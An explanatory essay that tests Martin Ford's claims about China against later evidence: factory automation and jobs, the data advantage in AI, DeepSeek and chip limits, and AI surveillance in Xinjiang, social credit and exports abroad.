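# Martin Ford on China and the US–China AI competition

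## Who is Martin Ford, and what did he first say about China?

Martin Ford is an American author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), robots and how they affect work and incomes. He studied computer engineering at the University of Michigan and business at UCLA, and started a small software company in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. He has written four books, starting with *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). *Rise of the Robots* (2015) won the Financial Times and McKinsey Business Book of the Year Award. *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) collects his interviews with 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs, and *Rule of the Robots* (2021) is about how AI will change the economy and society. China is a secondary theme in his work. He first discussed China in 2015 as part of his argument about jobs, and only later treated it as a competitor of the United States in AI.

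That argument concerns customers as much as workers. Most people get their spending money from a job, so if machines take over a large share of jobs, people have less to spend and the companies that saved on labour find fewer buyers. In *The Robots Will Take Our Jobs. Then What?*, an interview with Tian and Mahajan (2015) for CKGSB Knowledge, the magazine of a Chinese business school, Ford traced the idea to his own firm. Software in the 1990s came on a CD-ROM with a printed manual, and somebody had to pack and ship them. Within a few years customers got their software electronically and the packing work was gone, which Ford took as a preview of the whole economy.

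His case also rests on a change in how computers acquire skills. A traditional program follows rules written by a programmer. Deep learning, the method behind most AI since about 2012, works from examples. Engineers feed data to an artificial neural network, a large set of simple mathematical units arranged in layers. They measure how far its output is from the right answer and slightly adjust the connections between the units to shrink the error. After many adjustments, the network can recognise a face or translate a sentence, though nobody wrote rules for either. Ford therefore told Tian and Mahajan that the word to watch is "predictable", because if a smart person could learn a job by studying a record of how someone else did it, a machine may one day learn it from the same record.

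Narrow AI does specific tasks, such as playing chess or spotting a faulty weld. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. In 2015, Ford said machines could already think "in a limited, specialized sense", but that a machine as smart as a human was an open question and probably not close. His warning about jobs depends only on narrow AI, because a robot that can do nothing but tighten screws can still displace a worker who does that all day.

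### The argument of June 2015

Ford applied this reasoning to China in a 2015 opinion article for The New York Times, *China's Troubling Robot Revolution*. He argued that Chinese workers too were about to lose factory jobs to machines, even though much of the world saw China as the place where those jobs went.

Ford began with three figures. The first was a 54 percent rise in 2014, which took Chinese factories to about a quarter of the world's "ranks" of industrial robots. This almost certainly refers to robots bought that year, not to all the robots in place, as "ranks" implies. Ford also cited a forecast that China would have the most installed robots only by 2017, and a country that already owned a quarter of them would probably have taken the lead sooner. Second, Midea, a maker of home appliances, planned to have machines do the work of 6,000 people by the end of 2015, roughly one in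 five of the workers in its home air-conditioner business. Third, Ford wrote that Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones for Apple, planned to automate about 70 percent of factory work within three years.

Ford inferred from this that Chinese factory jobs might disappear even faster than American ones had. As a precedent, he cited the loss of about 16 million factory jobs, roughly 15 percent of Chinese manufacturing employment, between 1995 and 2002, which he attributed to automation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Beijing was also closing and restructuring state-owned factories on a huge scale in those years, and Ford doesn't mention that in the article.

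The article's main argument is about timing. Investment in housing, factories and infrastructure made up nearly half of China's gross domestic product, while consumer spending made up only about a third, roughly half the American level. Ford called this unsustainable because investments must eventually earn a return, and Chinese households would have to buy what the factories made and rent the apartments. But households received too small a share of national income, and by some estimates they saved as much as 40 percent of their income, partly because they could not count on the state in illness, unemployment or old age. China therefore had to raise household incomes and lower the saving rate at the same time, and Ford thought automation would make both harder.

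Countries that industrialized earlier had an easier path. The United States, and later Japan and South Korea, built a middle class on factory wages and then moved into services, when machines could do much less. China would have to make the same transition "in the robotic age".

Ford thought China's options for training displaced workers for better jobs were already limited. In mid-2013 only about half of that year's graduates had found work, and more than a fifth of the previous year's were still unemployed. One analysis found that 43 percent of Chinese workers considered themselves overeducated for their jobs. Ford expected that AI would then begin to displace office workers too, especially at the entry level. He wrote that a stronger safety net might persuade people to save less, but that the government would probably have to supplement incomes directly eventually. He concluded that China,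 whose brittle political system depended on fast growth, could become "ground zero" for the disruption.

Ford gave two interviews that August. In one, Tian and Mahajan asked him about Foxconn's robots, and he answered that China would soon have more robots than any other country but still had very few per worker, so it had a long way to go. He was more worried about services, which are supposed to absorb people who leave the factories, because the same technology was arriving there too. In China, he said, everything was happening at once. In the other interview, China Daily's *For whom the robot's bell tolls* (Yang, 2015), he described a process that would run for many years, with the number of robots growing all the time. He also said that robots might bring some factories back to the United States, but "there are still no jobs for people", and that in electronics the whole supply chain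 was by then in China.

### Robot numbers and the Foxconn target

Ford was right about robots in China and, if anything, understated the case. Chinese factories had 2,027,000 industrial robots at work in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). That is about 4.5 times as many as in Japan, which ranks second, according to the IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The IFR's latest count, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, up 20 percent in a year and 59 percent of the world total. The United States, now the second-largest market, installed almost 38,500.

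His remark about robots per worker also still holds. The International Federation of Robotics counts 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in China, compared with 1,220 in South Korea, 449 in Germany and 446 in Japan. China is well behind all three even after eleven years of record robot buying, so most of the automation Ford had in mind may still be to come.

The 70 percent figure for Foxconn dates from February 2015, when the company's chief executive, Terry Gou, said in news footage that robots and automation would probably complete 70 percent of its assembly line work in three years, as CIO reported in *Foxconn expects robots to take over more factory work*. Ford repeated the number accurately, but he changed "assembly line work" to "factory work" and presented a probable outcome as a plan. About two weeks after Ford's article, Gou told shareholders that reporters had misquoted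 him and that robots would take over 30 percent of the manpower in five years, according to TechCentral.ie's *Foxconn CEO backpedals on robot takeover*. The company then called the 70 percent reports erroneous and said its target for its Chinese factories was 30 percent by 2020, as He Huifeng wrote in *Foxconn's Foxbot army close to hitting the Chinese market*.

Gou's numbers warranted caution even before that. In 2011 Foxconn announced that it would have a million robots within three years, but at the end of 2012 it had 30,000, according to Quartz. By July 2015 it had just over 50,000 robots and more than a million employees, most of whom still did the repetitive work meant for robots, according to China Labour Bulletin's *What ever happened to Terry Gou's dream of one million Foxconn robots?* (2015). Foxconn was already slowing its automation by then. Its managers found that people were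 cheaper and adapted faster to products that change every year, as He Huifeng reported in *Foxconn hits bumps in road to full automation*.

Apple had the same problem. It opened an automation lab in 2012 and closed it in 2018 because robots lacked the dexterity and flexibility to assemble its products, according to Tech Brew's *Apple's Automation Projects Didn't Help Manufacturing* (2020). The lab's goal was to halve the human labour needed. Foxconn used about 100,000 robots across all its manufacturing in 2019, according to AppleInsider's *How Apple learned automation can't match human skill*.

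So Foxconn did not come near 70 percent by 2018. It is harder to say whether it reached 30 percent by 2020, because a count of robots can't be converted into a share of the work. Foxconn clearly still needs many workers. Global Times reported in *Foxconn launches urgent multi-city recruitment drive in China* (2026) that in August 2026 the company's plants in Zhengzhou, Shenzhen, Nanning and other cities were urgently recruiting for the new iPhones, for jobs including assembly and quality inspection. The Zhengzhou plant had raised its hourly rate for temporary workers from 26 to 28 yuan since July.

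### Factory jobs, office jobs and consumers

Automation did replace some factory workers, as Ford described. Foxconn cut 60,000 jobs at a single plant in 2016 through automation, ten times the number at Midea that Ford had noted. Fortune (2016) concluded, as he had, that such cuts could hurt China's new consumers. These examples don't establish whether such cuts were typical.

The best evidence from inside the factories suggests that it was not, at least at the time. The economist Hongbin Li and his colleagues surveyed 1,115 manufacturers and nearly 8,850 of their workers in 2016, and the Stanford King Center's *Robot Inc* summarises the findings. Companies were not using robots to replace their current workers. Firms that bought robots tended to have high labour costs and many workers quitting, and they used the robots for dirty, hazardous or heavy manual work. Fitting components into mobile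 phones still had to be done by hand. Workers saw robots as a good thing.

This is a problem for the 2015 article because it reverses the cause. Ford pictured robots pushing people out of work they would otherwise have kept. According to Li, factories bought robots for jobs they were struggling to fill, because wages were rising fast and the labour force was shrinking. Ford discussed China's weak pension system but not its shrinking workforce, which may be the article's largest omission. The survey is limited, though, because it dates from an early stage of the robot boom, and a company that stops hiring removes jobs without dismissing anybody.

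Ten years later, labour shortage is still the usual explanation for China's demand for robots. The robotics federation expects the shortage to keep driving that demand, with installations growing by an average of 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation represents robot makers, so it has an interest in this explanation. But *Embodied AI*, a report by the Berlin think tank MERICS, also lists a growing labour shortage and rising labour costs among the causes.

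MERICS is worried about jobs, however. It cites estimates that robots could replace at least 70 percent of China's manufacturing jobs, and it notes that nearly 300 million migrant workers typically have insecure work and no safety net. Those estimates concern what robots might eventually do. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer of humanoid robots, says the humanoids now in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. These figures don't show how many factory jobs have been lost to robots since 2015, but the rapid job losses Ford thought possible are hard to reconcile with plants paying bonuses to attract assembly workers.

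His brief passage on office work has held up better than his main argument. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026), opens with a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues. A translator in Chengdu says pay in his trade has fallen by more than half. The number of live-action short dramas made for mobile phones dropped by about 75 percent in a year as producers turned to AI. These individual cases and single trades do not establish a national rate of job loss, but they come from the skilled occupations in which Ford doubted that China could find room for workers trying to move up. MERICS puts youth unemployment at around 17 percent.

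Chinese economists have made an argument about demand very similar to Ford's. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, surveys their writing and finds that almost all expect AI to hurt employment and incomes in the near term and further weaken already weak consumer demand. Several describe a vicious circle in which people who lose work spend less, and companies with falling sales save money by using AI to cut more staff. The economists also raise Ford's other worries, including too few jobs for graduates and a safety net that could take ten or twenty years to build. On 23 October 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be prudent about the pace of AI deployment in labour-intensive industries. Farquharson says such a clear request to slow down is new.

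Ford was right that China would find it hard to shift its economy towards consumers. Economists still describe household demand as weak, though Farquharson gives no current consumption share to compare with Ford's "about a third". There is less support for his view that factory robots would be the cause, because the economists treat weak demand as an existing problem that AI is about to worsen and don't show that a decade of robots produced it. The mechanism he described in 2015 looks more plausible in 2026 than it did then, mainly because software has started to automate office jobs.

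In his 2015 article, Ford wrote about China as a victim of automation. He mentioned Foxconn and Midea as buyers of robots, named no Chinese AI company, and used the United States as an example of a country that got rich before robots arrived. Xinhua reports that Chinese firms now supply 55 percent of the industrial robots installed in China, which the article did not anticipate. Ford wrote about China as a rival only in his later work.

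## Why does Ford think China can rival the United States in AI?

In *Architects of Intelligence*, Ford (2018) wanted to ask leading AI researchers, among other things, whether to worry about an AI "arms race", or that authoritarian countries, "particularly China, may eventually take the lead". He also listed Baidu and Tencent, the Chinese search and messaging companies, with Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple as firms that had invested heavily in deep learning and built it into their businesses.

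Ford was still asking about China's AI rather than making a forecast. The three subjects he raised in every interview were jobs, the path to AGI and the risks of AI. China came up in some of the conversations, and Software Engineering Daily's *Architects of Intelligence with Martin Ford* (2019) lists how China's adoption of AI would differ from America's as one of his recurring questions.

Ford's choice of experts limits what the book can tell readers about China. Nineteen of the 23 worked in the United States and the other four in Canada or Britain, so none spoke from inside a Chinese company or university. Andrew Ng had the closest connection, having worked at Baidu as well as Google. Ford noted that more than half of the nineteen came from other countries, including China, and took this as dramatic evidence that American leadership in technology depends on skilled immigration. This is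 the closest he comes to an argument about talent, and it implies that the United States would lose part of its lead if such people stayed at home.

Ford discusses China mainly in a chapter of *Rule of the Robots* (2021) called "China and the Rise of the AI Surveillance State". In a review of the book, the science writer Brian Clegg praises its detail on how China uses AI. He says Ford then turns to the West and to a dilemma for the United States, which may fall behind if its AI workers refuse projects whose politics they dislike. Rivalry seems to be a smaller theme than surveillance, and the publisher's description of the book mentions China only in connection with social control.

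One reader in NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, a page of comments by people who received advance copies, reports that the book attributes China's strength to stolen technology and to innovation by its big companies. Copying could help China catch up, but once level it would have nobody to copy, so it could take the lead only through innovation.

### The 2017 plan

In July 2017, a year before *Architects of Intelligence*, China's State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which is available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs and lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set targets for the core AI industry's yearly output of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025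 and 1 trillion by 2030.

Shen describes in *AI Dreams and Authoritarian Nightmares* how ministries, local authorities, companies and universities backed the plan with extensive financing and political support. In late 2017, the science ministry also assigned fields to leading companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek.

The plan strongly suggests that China intends to lead in AI, but it is poor evidence that China can, partly because its numerical targets measure sales. A country could meet a trillion-yuan target by selling AI products built on methods that other countries invented, without leading the field itself.

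### The data advantage

In a 2021 interview, FUTURES Podcast's *Artificial Intelligence Will Transform Everything w/ Martin Ford*, Ford explained what makes anyone strong in AI. He said the algorithms behind deep learning are old, and the first neural networks date from the 1940s. The algorithms began to work well about ten years before the interview because computers had become fast enough and there was an enormous amount of data to train on. So, he said, "whoever owns lots of data will have an advantage".

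His example was Tesla, which had hundreds of thousands of cars on the road with cameras recording continually as people drove. He did not apply the point to China in that passage. When he mentioned China, he talked about competition and military uses.

The data advantage works as a loop. A service with many users collects many records of what people search for, buy, say or correct. Engineers train a model on those records, and it makes fewer mistakes. The better service attracts more users, who leave more records. If nothing interrupts the loop, a small early lead can grow until nobody can catch up.

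For that to happen, the records must concern the task the model is meant to do, and extra records must still improve the model enough for users to notice and switch. For a whole country, companies must also be able to use each other's records, because no one company holds them all. Alibaba and Tencent are competitors, and neither can train on the other's records just because both are Chinese.

Tesla turned out to be an awkward example. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, had been giving the public driverless rides in Phoenix since October 2020, with a few hundred cars. Tesla, with a far larger fleet, opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 and put an employee in each car to monitor it. Waymo had laser sensors and detailed maps of the streets it served, which evidently mattered more than the number of cars. Ford had hedged by calling Tesla a mixture of real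 advantage and hype, and by saying its "full self-driving" system was nothing like true self-driving.

### Kai-Fu Lee's case for China

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's Chinese operation and published *AI Superpowers* in 2018, did the most to turn the data advantage into an argument about China. He told IEEE Spectrum that AI had moved from an era of discovery to an era of implementation. Because many practitioners already knew the algorithms, he said, the winners would be those with speed, execution, capital and data, and he thought China had an edge in each.

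Michael Chui of McKinsey offered some support for the idea that algorithms spread easily, at least from the West to China. He pointed out that many Chinese developers read English-language papers and even help write them, while very few Western practitioners can read what their Chinese colleagues publish in Chinese.

In Lee's version of the loop, more users also bring in more revenue, which pays for more scientists and machines and so leads to better models. He called China the Saudi Arabia of data, saying it had about three times as many mobile internet users as the United States, ten times the food deliveries, fifty times the mobile payments and three hundred times the shared-bicycle rides. Mobile payments in China came to $18.8 trillion in 2017, well above the country's gross domestic product of $12.9 trillion. Plus' *AI Superpowers*, a review in a Hong Kong accountancy magazine, quotes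 him as saying that China had already passed the United States as the largest producer of data by volume.

On this basis, Lee predicted that China would overtake the United States as the global leader in AI within a decade, according to Chandler (2018) in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. A review in *Judicature* reports that he expected China to be ahead within five years in internet AI, such as recommendation systems, and in perception AI, such as face and speech recognition. He was less optimistic about China's prospects in other fields. In AI for business customers, he scored the United States ahead by 90 to 10 and expected it still to lead by 70 to 30 five years later.

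The ten-year forecast runs to 2028, so it has not failed yet. The perception forecast was reasonable, since Chinese companies were already near the top of the US government's face recognition tests in 2018. But later events have undermined the premise, because discovery still mattered a great deal. In 2017, Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design that made large language models possible. These models learn to continue text and can then answer questions or write software. They became the centre of the field after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. American companies were also the first to turn the discovery into a widely popular product.

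### Is data like oil?

Ford compares data to "the new oil" in *Rule of the Robots*, according to another NetGalley reader. Jeffrey Ding, who studied Chinese AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has questioned this comparison, including in an interview with McKinsey.

Data is far less interchangeable than oil, which runs much the same engines whichever well it comes from. Data from three hundred times as many bicycle rides may help a company decide where to leave its bicycles, but it will not teach a model to read an X-ray, and records of Chinese shoppers may be a poor guide to shoppers in Brazil. Data is also not used up as oil is, so any number of companies can train on copies of the same text.

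The last difference concerns quantity. The tenth barrel of oil does as much work as the first, but each additional record usually teaches a model less than the one before. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration and not Ford's own. Suppose a model's error falls in proportion to the amount of training data raised to the power −0.1:

error = k × N^(−0.1)

Here N is the number of examples and k is a constant. If a country has four times as much data, its error is multiplied by 4^(−0.1), or about 0.87, a cut of 13 percent. Ten times as much data cuts the error by about 21 percent. To halve the error, the country would need 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data.

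The exponent is reasonable. OpenAI researchers measured about 0.095 for language models in 2020, though they were measuring prediction quality rather than simply counting mistakes. The exponent varies a lot by task, and a steeper curve would make data more valuable. A 13 percent cut can also matter commercially if customers choose whichever product is slightly better. Still, on a curve like this, a rival with a quarter of the data could plausibly make up the difference with a better algorithm or a larger computer.

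Overall, Ding thought people exaggerated China's strength in AI, as he told Fortune (Vanian 2019, *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*). He had tried to measure that strength in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* by scoring countries on hardware, data, research and commercial activity. China scored about half as high as the United States and led only in data. Ding and Lee agreed that China had more data but disagreed about how much that mattered. An index that gave data most of the weight would have produced a result closer to Lee's view.

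### Where government data did help

The best evidence for a Chinese data advantage comes from facial recognition. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, Beraja presents the work as a case of AI policy fostering innovation. A company that runs software for the police may get access to large amounts of video that no private firm could collect, and it can use what it learns in products for shops, banks or offices.

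A government contract also brings money, prestige and connections, any of which might help a company grow. To separate out the effect of data, the economists compared contracts from agencies with many surveillance cameras, which could offer a lot of video, with contracts from agencies that had few. Companies that won the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those that won the data-poor ones.

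This evidence supports Ford's general statement, and the comparison makes it much more convincing than a count of Chinese smartphone users. But it applies to a narrow case. The video closely matched the commercial task, since a model that finds faces in a street can find them in a shop. The data also came from the state rather than from the usual loop of users and better products. And the study measures how much software the companies made, not whether it was better than American companies' software.

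### DeepSeek, open models and chips

China's data advantage is less clear for language models, which learn mainly from text. Much of that text comes from the open web, where there is far more English than Chinese. Records of food deliveries and mobile payments do little to teach a model to write software. If consumer data were the deciding factor, China's best language models should have come from Alibaba or Tencent, which have hundreds of millions of users.

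DeepSeek, the company that surprised the world, was a small firm that grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou and had hardly any consumer business. By its own account, it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta had trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, the leading American open-weight model of that year, on roughly the same amount. But DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time, compared with about 31 million for Meta, and V3 did better on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. Much of the saving came from V3's design, which uses only about 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training sets) for each token.

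DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, followed in January 2025 and caused a temporary loss of almost $600 billion in the market value of the American chipmaker Nvidia in one day. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek is an example of both borrowing and invention, the two parts of the explanation that the NetGalley reader found in Ford. V3's efficient design was still clearly a Chinese engineering achievement.

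Researchers at the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. The United States can still attract many of the best people, but China can now build a leading laboratory mostly from people it trained itself. That would have been harder to guess in 2018 from the list of people Ford interviewed.

In December 2026, the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the American ones by some months. So China is a rival, as Ford thought it might be, but it has not taken the lead.

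A speaker in the podcast episode *China's Not the Problem. We Are* argues that American companies are racing to AGI while Chinese companies pursue several different goals. Chinese developers want to keep pace with the best American models, but they also work on making models smaller and cheaper to run, and on getting AI to as many users as possible. As part of this strategy, they give models away, and people around the world, including in Silicon Valley, download them and adapt them with their own data.

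This strategy conflicts with the data advantage. When a company in California runs a Chinese model on its own computers, the Chinese developer normally receives no record of what anyone asked or how well the model answered. The developer gains influence and reputation but gives up the user data that is supposed to improve its next model. Developers who thought this data was the decisive resource would presumably be more reluctant to give it up.

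Chinese AI developers are short of compute. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had made less powerful to comply with the rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models, and attributed this to using less computation in training.

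Ford's 2021 list also included fast computers, along with algorithms and data. He said that whoever owned the data would have the advantage, but DeepSeek had matched Meta's supply of text and still named chips as its main obstacle.

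## What does Ford say about AI surveillance in China and beyond?

Ford is more definite about surveillance than about anything else to do with China. According to the publisher's description of *Rule of the Robots*, AI gives authoritarian governments such as China's "unprecedented mechanisms for social control". In *Rise of the Robots: Interview with Martin Ford*, he told Mills (2017) that authoritarian states could use AI to control their populations. By 2021 he was speaking specifically about China, saying in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that life there would become "more Orwellian", with "every aspect of your life tracked". He said people there might not notice or care, like a frog in slowly heating water. He also feared that China would export its world view along with the technology.

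However, when he listed near-term dangers on the FUTURES Podcast that year, he named lost jobs, weapons, security threats, bias and deepfakes, but not surveillance. He seems to think of surveillance mainly as something China does.

Whether the new methods are "unprecedented" depends on how much labour they save. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and nearly twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people, and still could not watch everyone. Cameras alone don't solve this problem, because somebody has to watch the footage. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of Chinese police technology, treats the need for human viewers as the main constraint that AI is meant to remove.

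### From a camera to a police visit

A facial recognition system first finds the faces in a video frame and rotates and crops each one to a standard position. A neural network then turns the face into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Engineers have trained the network on many photographs of the same people, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people do not. To compare list a with list b, the software typically calculates

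similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction. It compares each new face with every face in a database and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold that the operator has chosen.

A face match gives the police a name and, in China, an identity number, which people also need to register a phone, open a payment account or buy a train ticket. The police can then link the face to calls, purchases and journeys, and write rules that flag certain combinations. In an Atlantic article excerpted in *China Is Building A Real-Time, AI Surveillance State Autocracy* (Low, 2020), Ross Andersen imagines a completed system in which AI instantly identifies everyone who enters a public space and matches them to their personal data.

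Real systems are a long way from that, partly because even a low error rate produces many false alerts when a system makes billions of comparisons. Suppose, for illustration, that a city's cameras capture a million faces a day and compare each with a list of 10,000 wanted people, making 10 billion comparisons. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, it produces 10,000 false alerts a day. If 100 wanted people walk past and the system catches 90 of them, fewer than one alert in a hundred is correct. The operator can raise the threshold until false matches happen once in 100 million comparisons, which reduces false alerts to 100 a day, but the system will then miss more wanted people. Poor light, old photographs and turned heads make this trade-off worse.

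The joined records also have faults, because families share phones, officials mistype names, and databases built by different agencies are often incompatible. An officer then has to visit the person the computer has flagged. Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order* that surveillance AI still depends on people to prepare the data and act on the results. So AI reduces the work of watching people much more than the work of following up, and a government that wants to control people closely also needs many police.

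### Xinjiang

China has that combination in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live. A Goodreads reviewer with an advance copy of *Rule of the Robots* says that Ford made "chilling reference" to a surveillance system that had put more than 1.8 million Uyghurs in camps.

The figure is at the top of the range of estimates. In 2019, the researcher Adrian Zenz extrapolated from leaked documents to reach an upper estimate of 1.8 million. Shen puts the number of Uyghurs and Kazakhs sent to the camps at more than one million, and says the authorities detained many of them for things that Chinese law does not forbid.

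Leaked documents support the claim that surveillance put people in the camps. Police in Xinjiang use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines checkpoint scans, phone data and reports by officials. The documents, leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, show that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious. Within days, officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, together about two-thirds of those flagged.

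But much of this system was AI only in a loose sense. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found fairly simple rules. The app flagged people for investigation if they used too much electricity, had certain foreign messaging software or avoided the front door. Officers and neighbourhood officials had entered much of the information by hand. The leadership had decided on mass detention, and the platform helped it choose whom to detain. Describing the system as mostly AI would exaggerate what the software could do and play down the work of the people who ran it.

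Some of the technology may not work at all. *Turning ghosts into humans* (Clarke, 2021) describes a man strapped into a restraining chair while software reads his face for signs of a "negative mindset". Psychologists have found no reliable way to infer what a person feels from facial movements, but a false result can still do great harm if the police believe it.

The firms involved include SenseTime, Hikvision, Dahua and Huawei, which slides presented to the New Mexico Legislature list among China's "national champions" in AI. The slides put investment in Xinjiang's infrastructure at over $100 billion and show a system that can replay a person's movements and find everybody in a household from one member. In October 2019, the United States put Hikvision, Dahua and SenseTime on a trade blacklist over their role in Xinjiang.

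More recent evidence suggests wider ambitions. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned a user, probably linked to a Chinese government body, who wanted help with a proposal for a tool that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn police about Uyghurs' travel. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built it. In December 2025 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute described Chinese work on language models for Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, partly to monitor what people say online. Few human censors read those languages, so AI could reduce the need for the kind of labour that used to limit surveillance.

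### Does it stop protests?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best test of the "social control" claim outside Xinjiang. It examines whether the surveillance technology police buy works. Three of the four economists who wrote it also did the research on how police data helps Chinese companies.

The researchers combined data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, the local police bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras. In IEEE Spectrum's *China's AI-Tocracy Quells Protests and Boosts AI Innovation*, Beraja said of unrest, "It predicts more [facial recognition technology] procurement."

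It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which the police can't control. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition, weather that would normally bring people out led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. Companies that won the contracts also produced about 49 percent more software in the following two years, according to MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges*, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

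This is good evidence for Ford, but the unrest data comes from news reports, and the use of weather in the analysis does not fix that weakness. A local government that buys more cameras may also get better at keeping protests out of the news, in which case the data would show a fall in unrest that never happened.

People in China still protest despite the surveillance. In November 2022 people demonstrated against the government's Covid restrictions in many of the country's most heavily watched cities, and the police tracked down some of them through their phones. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted 1,392 protests and other acts of dissent in China in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent more than a year earlier. Most concerned wages, property and similar grievances. Surveillance probably does more to keep local disputes from becoming organised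 movements than to keep people from complaining in the street.

Ford conceded to The Irish Times that Chinese citizens might get something in return, because crime rates "collapse" under AI surveillance. That claim is too strong. A 2019 review of 40 years of research on ordinary security cameras found that crime fell by about 13 percent where they were installed, with the clearest effects in car parks and no significant effect on violence. Facial recognition may reduce crime more, but China's crime figures come from the police, and crime has also fallen in many countries without this kind of surveillance. The journalists Josh Chin and Liza Lin found other benefits in Hangzhou, where surveillance technology had improved some people's lives, according to a Commonweal review of their book, which is mostly about repression.

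### Social credit

China has no single national score for each citizen, though many Western accounts of Chinese surveillance describe one. Wright (2018), for example, wrote in Foreign Affairs that the social credit scheme would compute "an integrated grade that reflects the quality of every citizen's conduct".

The government's 2014 social credit plan covered several loosely connected things. Most of the system concerns companies and records whether they pay taxes, meet safety rules and honour contracts. For individuals, the most important part is a court blacklist of people who can pay a debt but refuse to. They cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets until they settle it. Some cities experimented with points. Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident with 1,000 and added or deducted points for conduct, but few other places went as far, and in 2020 Beijing began to restrict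 local schemes. Sesame Credit, which many reports confused with the government's system, is a commercial score from Alibaba's payment affiliate. New national guidelines in March 2025 again dealt mainly with business credit, blacklists and shared records.

Little of this needs AI. The blacklist is essentially a list of names that ticket sellers check. It can be unjust, and it punishes people in areas of life unrelated to the debt, but it doesn't use a computer to grade everybody's behaviour.

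In his 2021 conversations with The Irish Times and the FUTURES Podcast, Ford spoke of tracking, which describes the work of the Chinese police much better than scoring does. But his phrase "every aspect of your life" still suggests a single combined record for each person, and outside Xinjiang the records are much more scattered.

### Sales to other governments

Ford worries about the export of both the equipment and the world view. The equipment exports are well documented. Scharre (2023) reports that Zimbabwe signed a deal with the Chinese company CloudWalk in 2018 for a national face database and monitoring at airports, railways and bus stations, and also describes sales to Malaysia and Ecuador. CloudWalk had also supplied police in Xinjiang, according to *Road to Digital Unfreedom* (2019). The political scientist Sheena Greitens counted more than 80 countries that had adopted Chinese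 surveillance platforms by 2020.

Buying a surveillance system doesn't always give a government a working police state. When The New York Times visited Ecuador's Chinese-built network in 2019, it found that more than 3,000 people were still needed to monitor the 4,300 cameras, largely by eye, and respond to what they saw. However, the domestic intelligence service also received the video.

The *AI-tocracy* economists also studied this trade, and Beraja includes the work in his lecture under the heading "the Ugly". They found that Chinese companies had made 201 export deals for facial recognition and American companies 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. They found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States, or in other advanced technology bought from China.

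That closely fits Ford's fear about equipment, but gives less support to his fear about the world view. Democratic institutions tended to weaken in the buying countries around the time of the purchases. However, a government that is already turning against its opponents has an obvious reason to buy cameras, so China may be meeting existing demand more than spreading a doctrine.

### Facial recognition in democracies

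An obvious objection to Ford's emphasis on China is that Western police and companies use the same tools. Leong (2019) argued that elected governments also tend to profile their citizens without enough respect for individual rights. Ford partly accepts this objection. According to The Irish Times, his example in *Rule of the Robots* is a 2019 shooting in Indiana. State police uploaded a witness's video to an app from the American company Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from websites and social media. The app found the gunman in a video that someone had posted with his name. The police solved the case in 20 minutes, although the gunman had never been arrested and had no driving licence.

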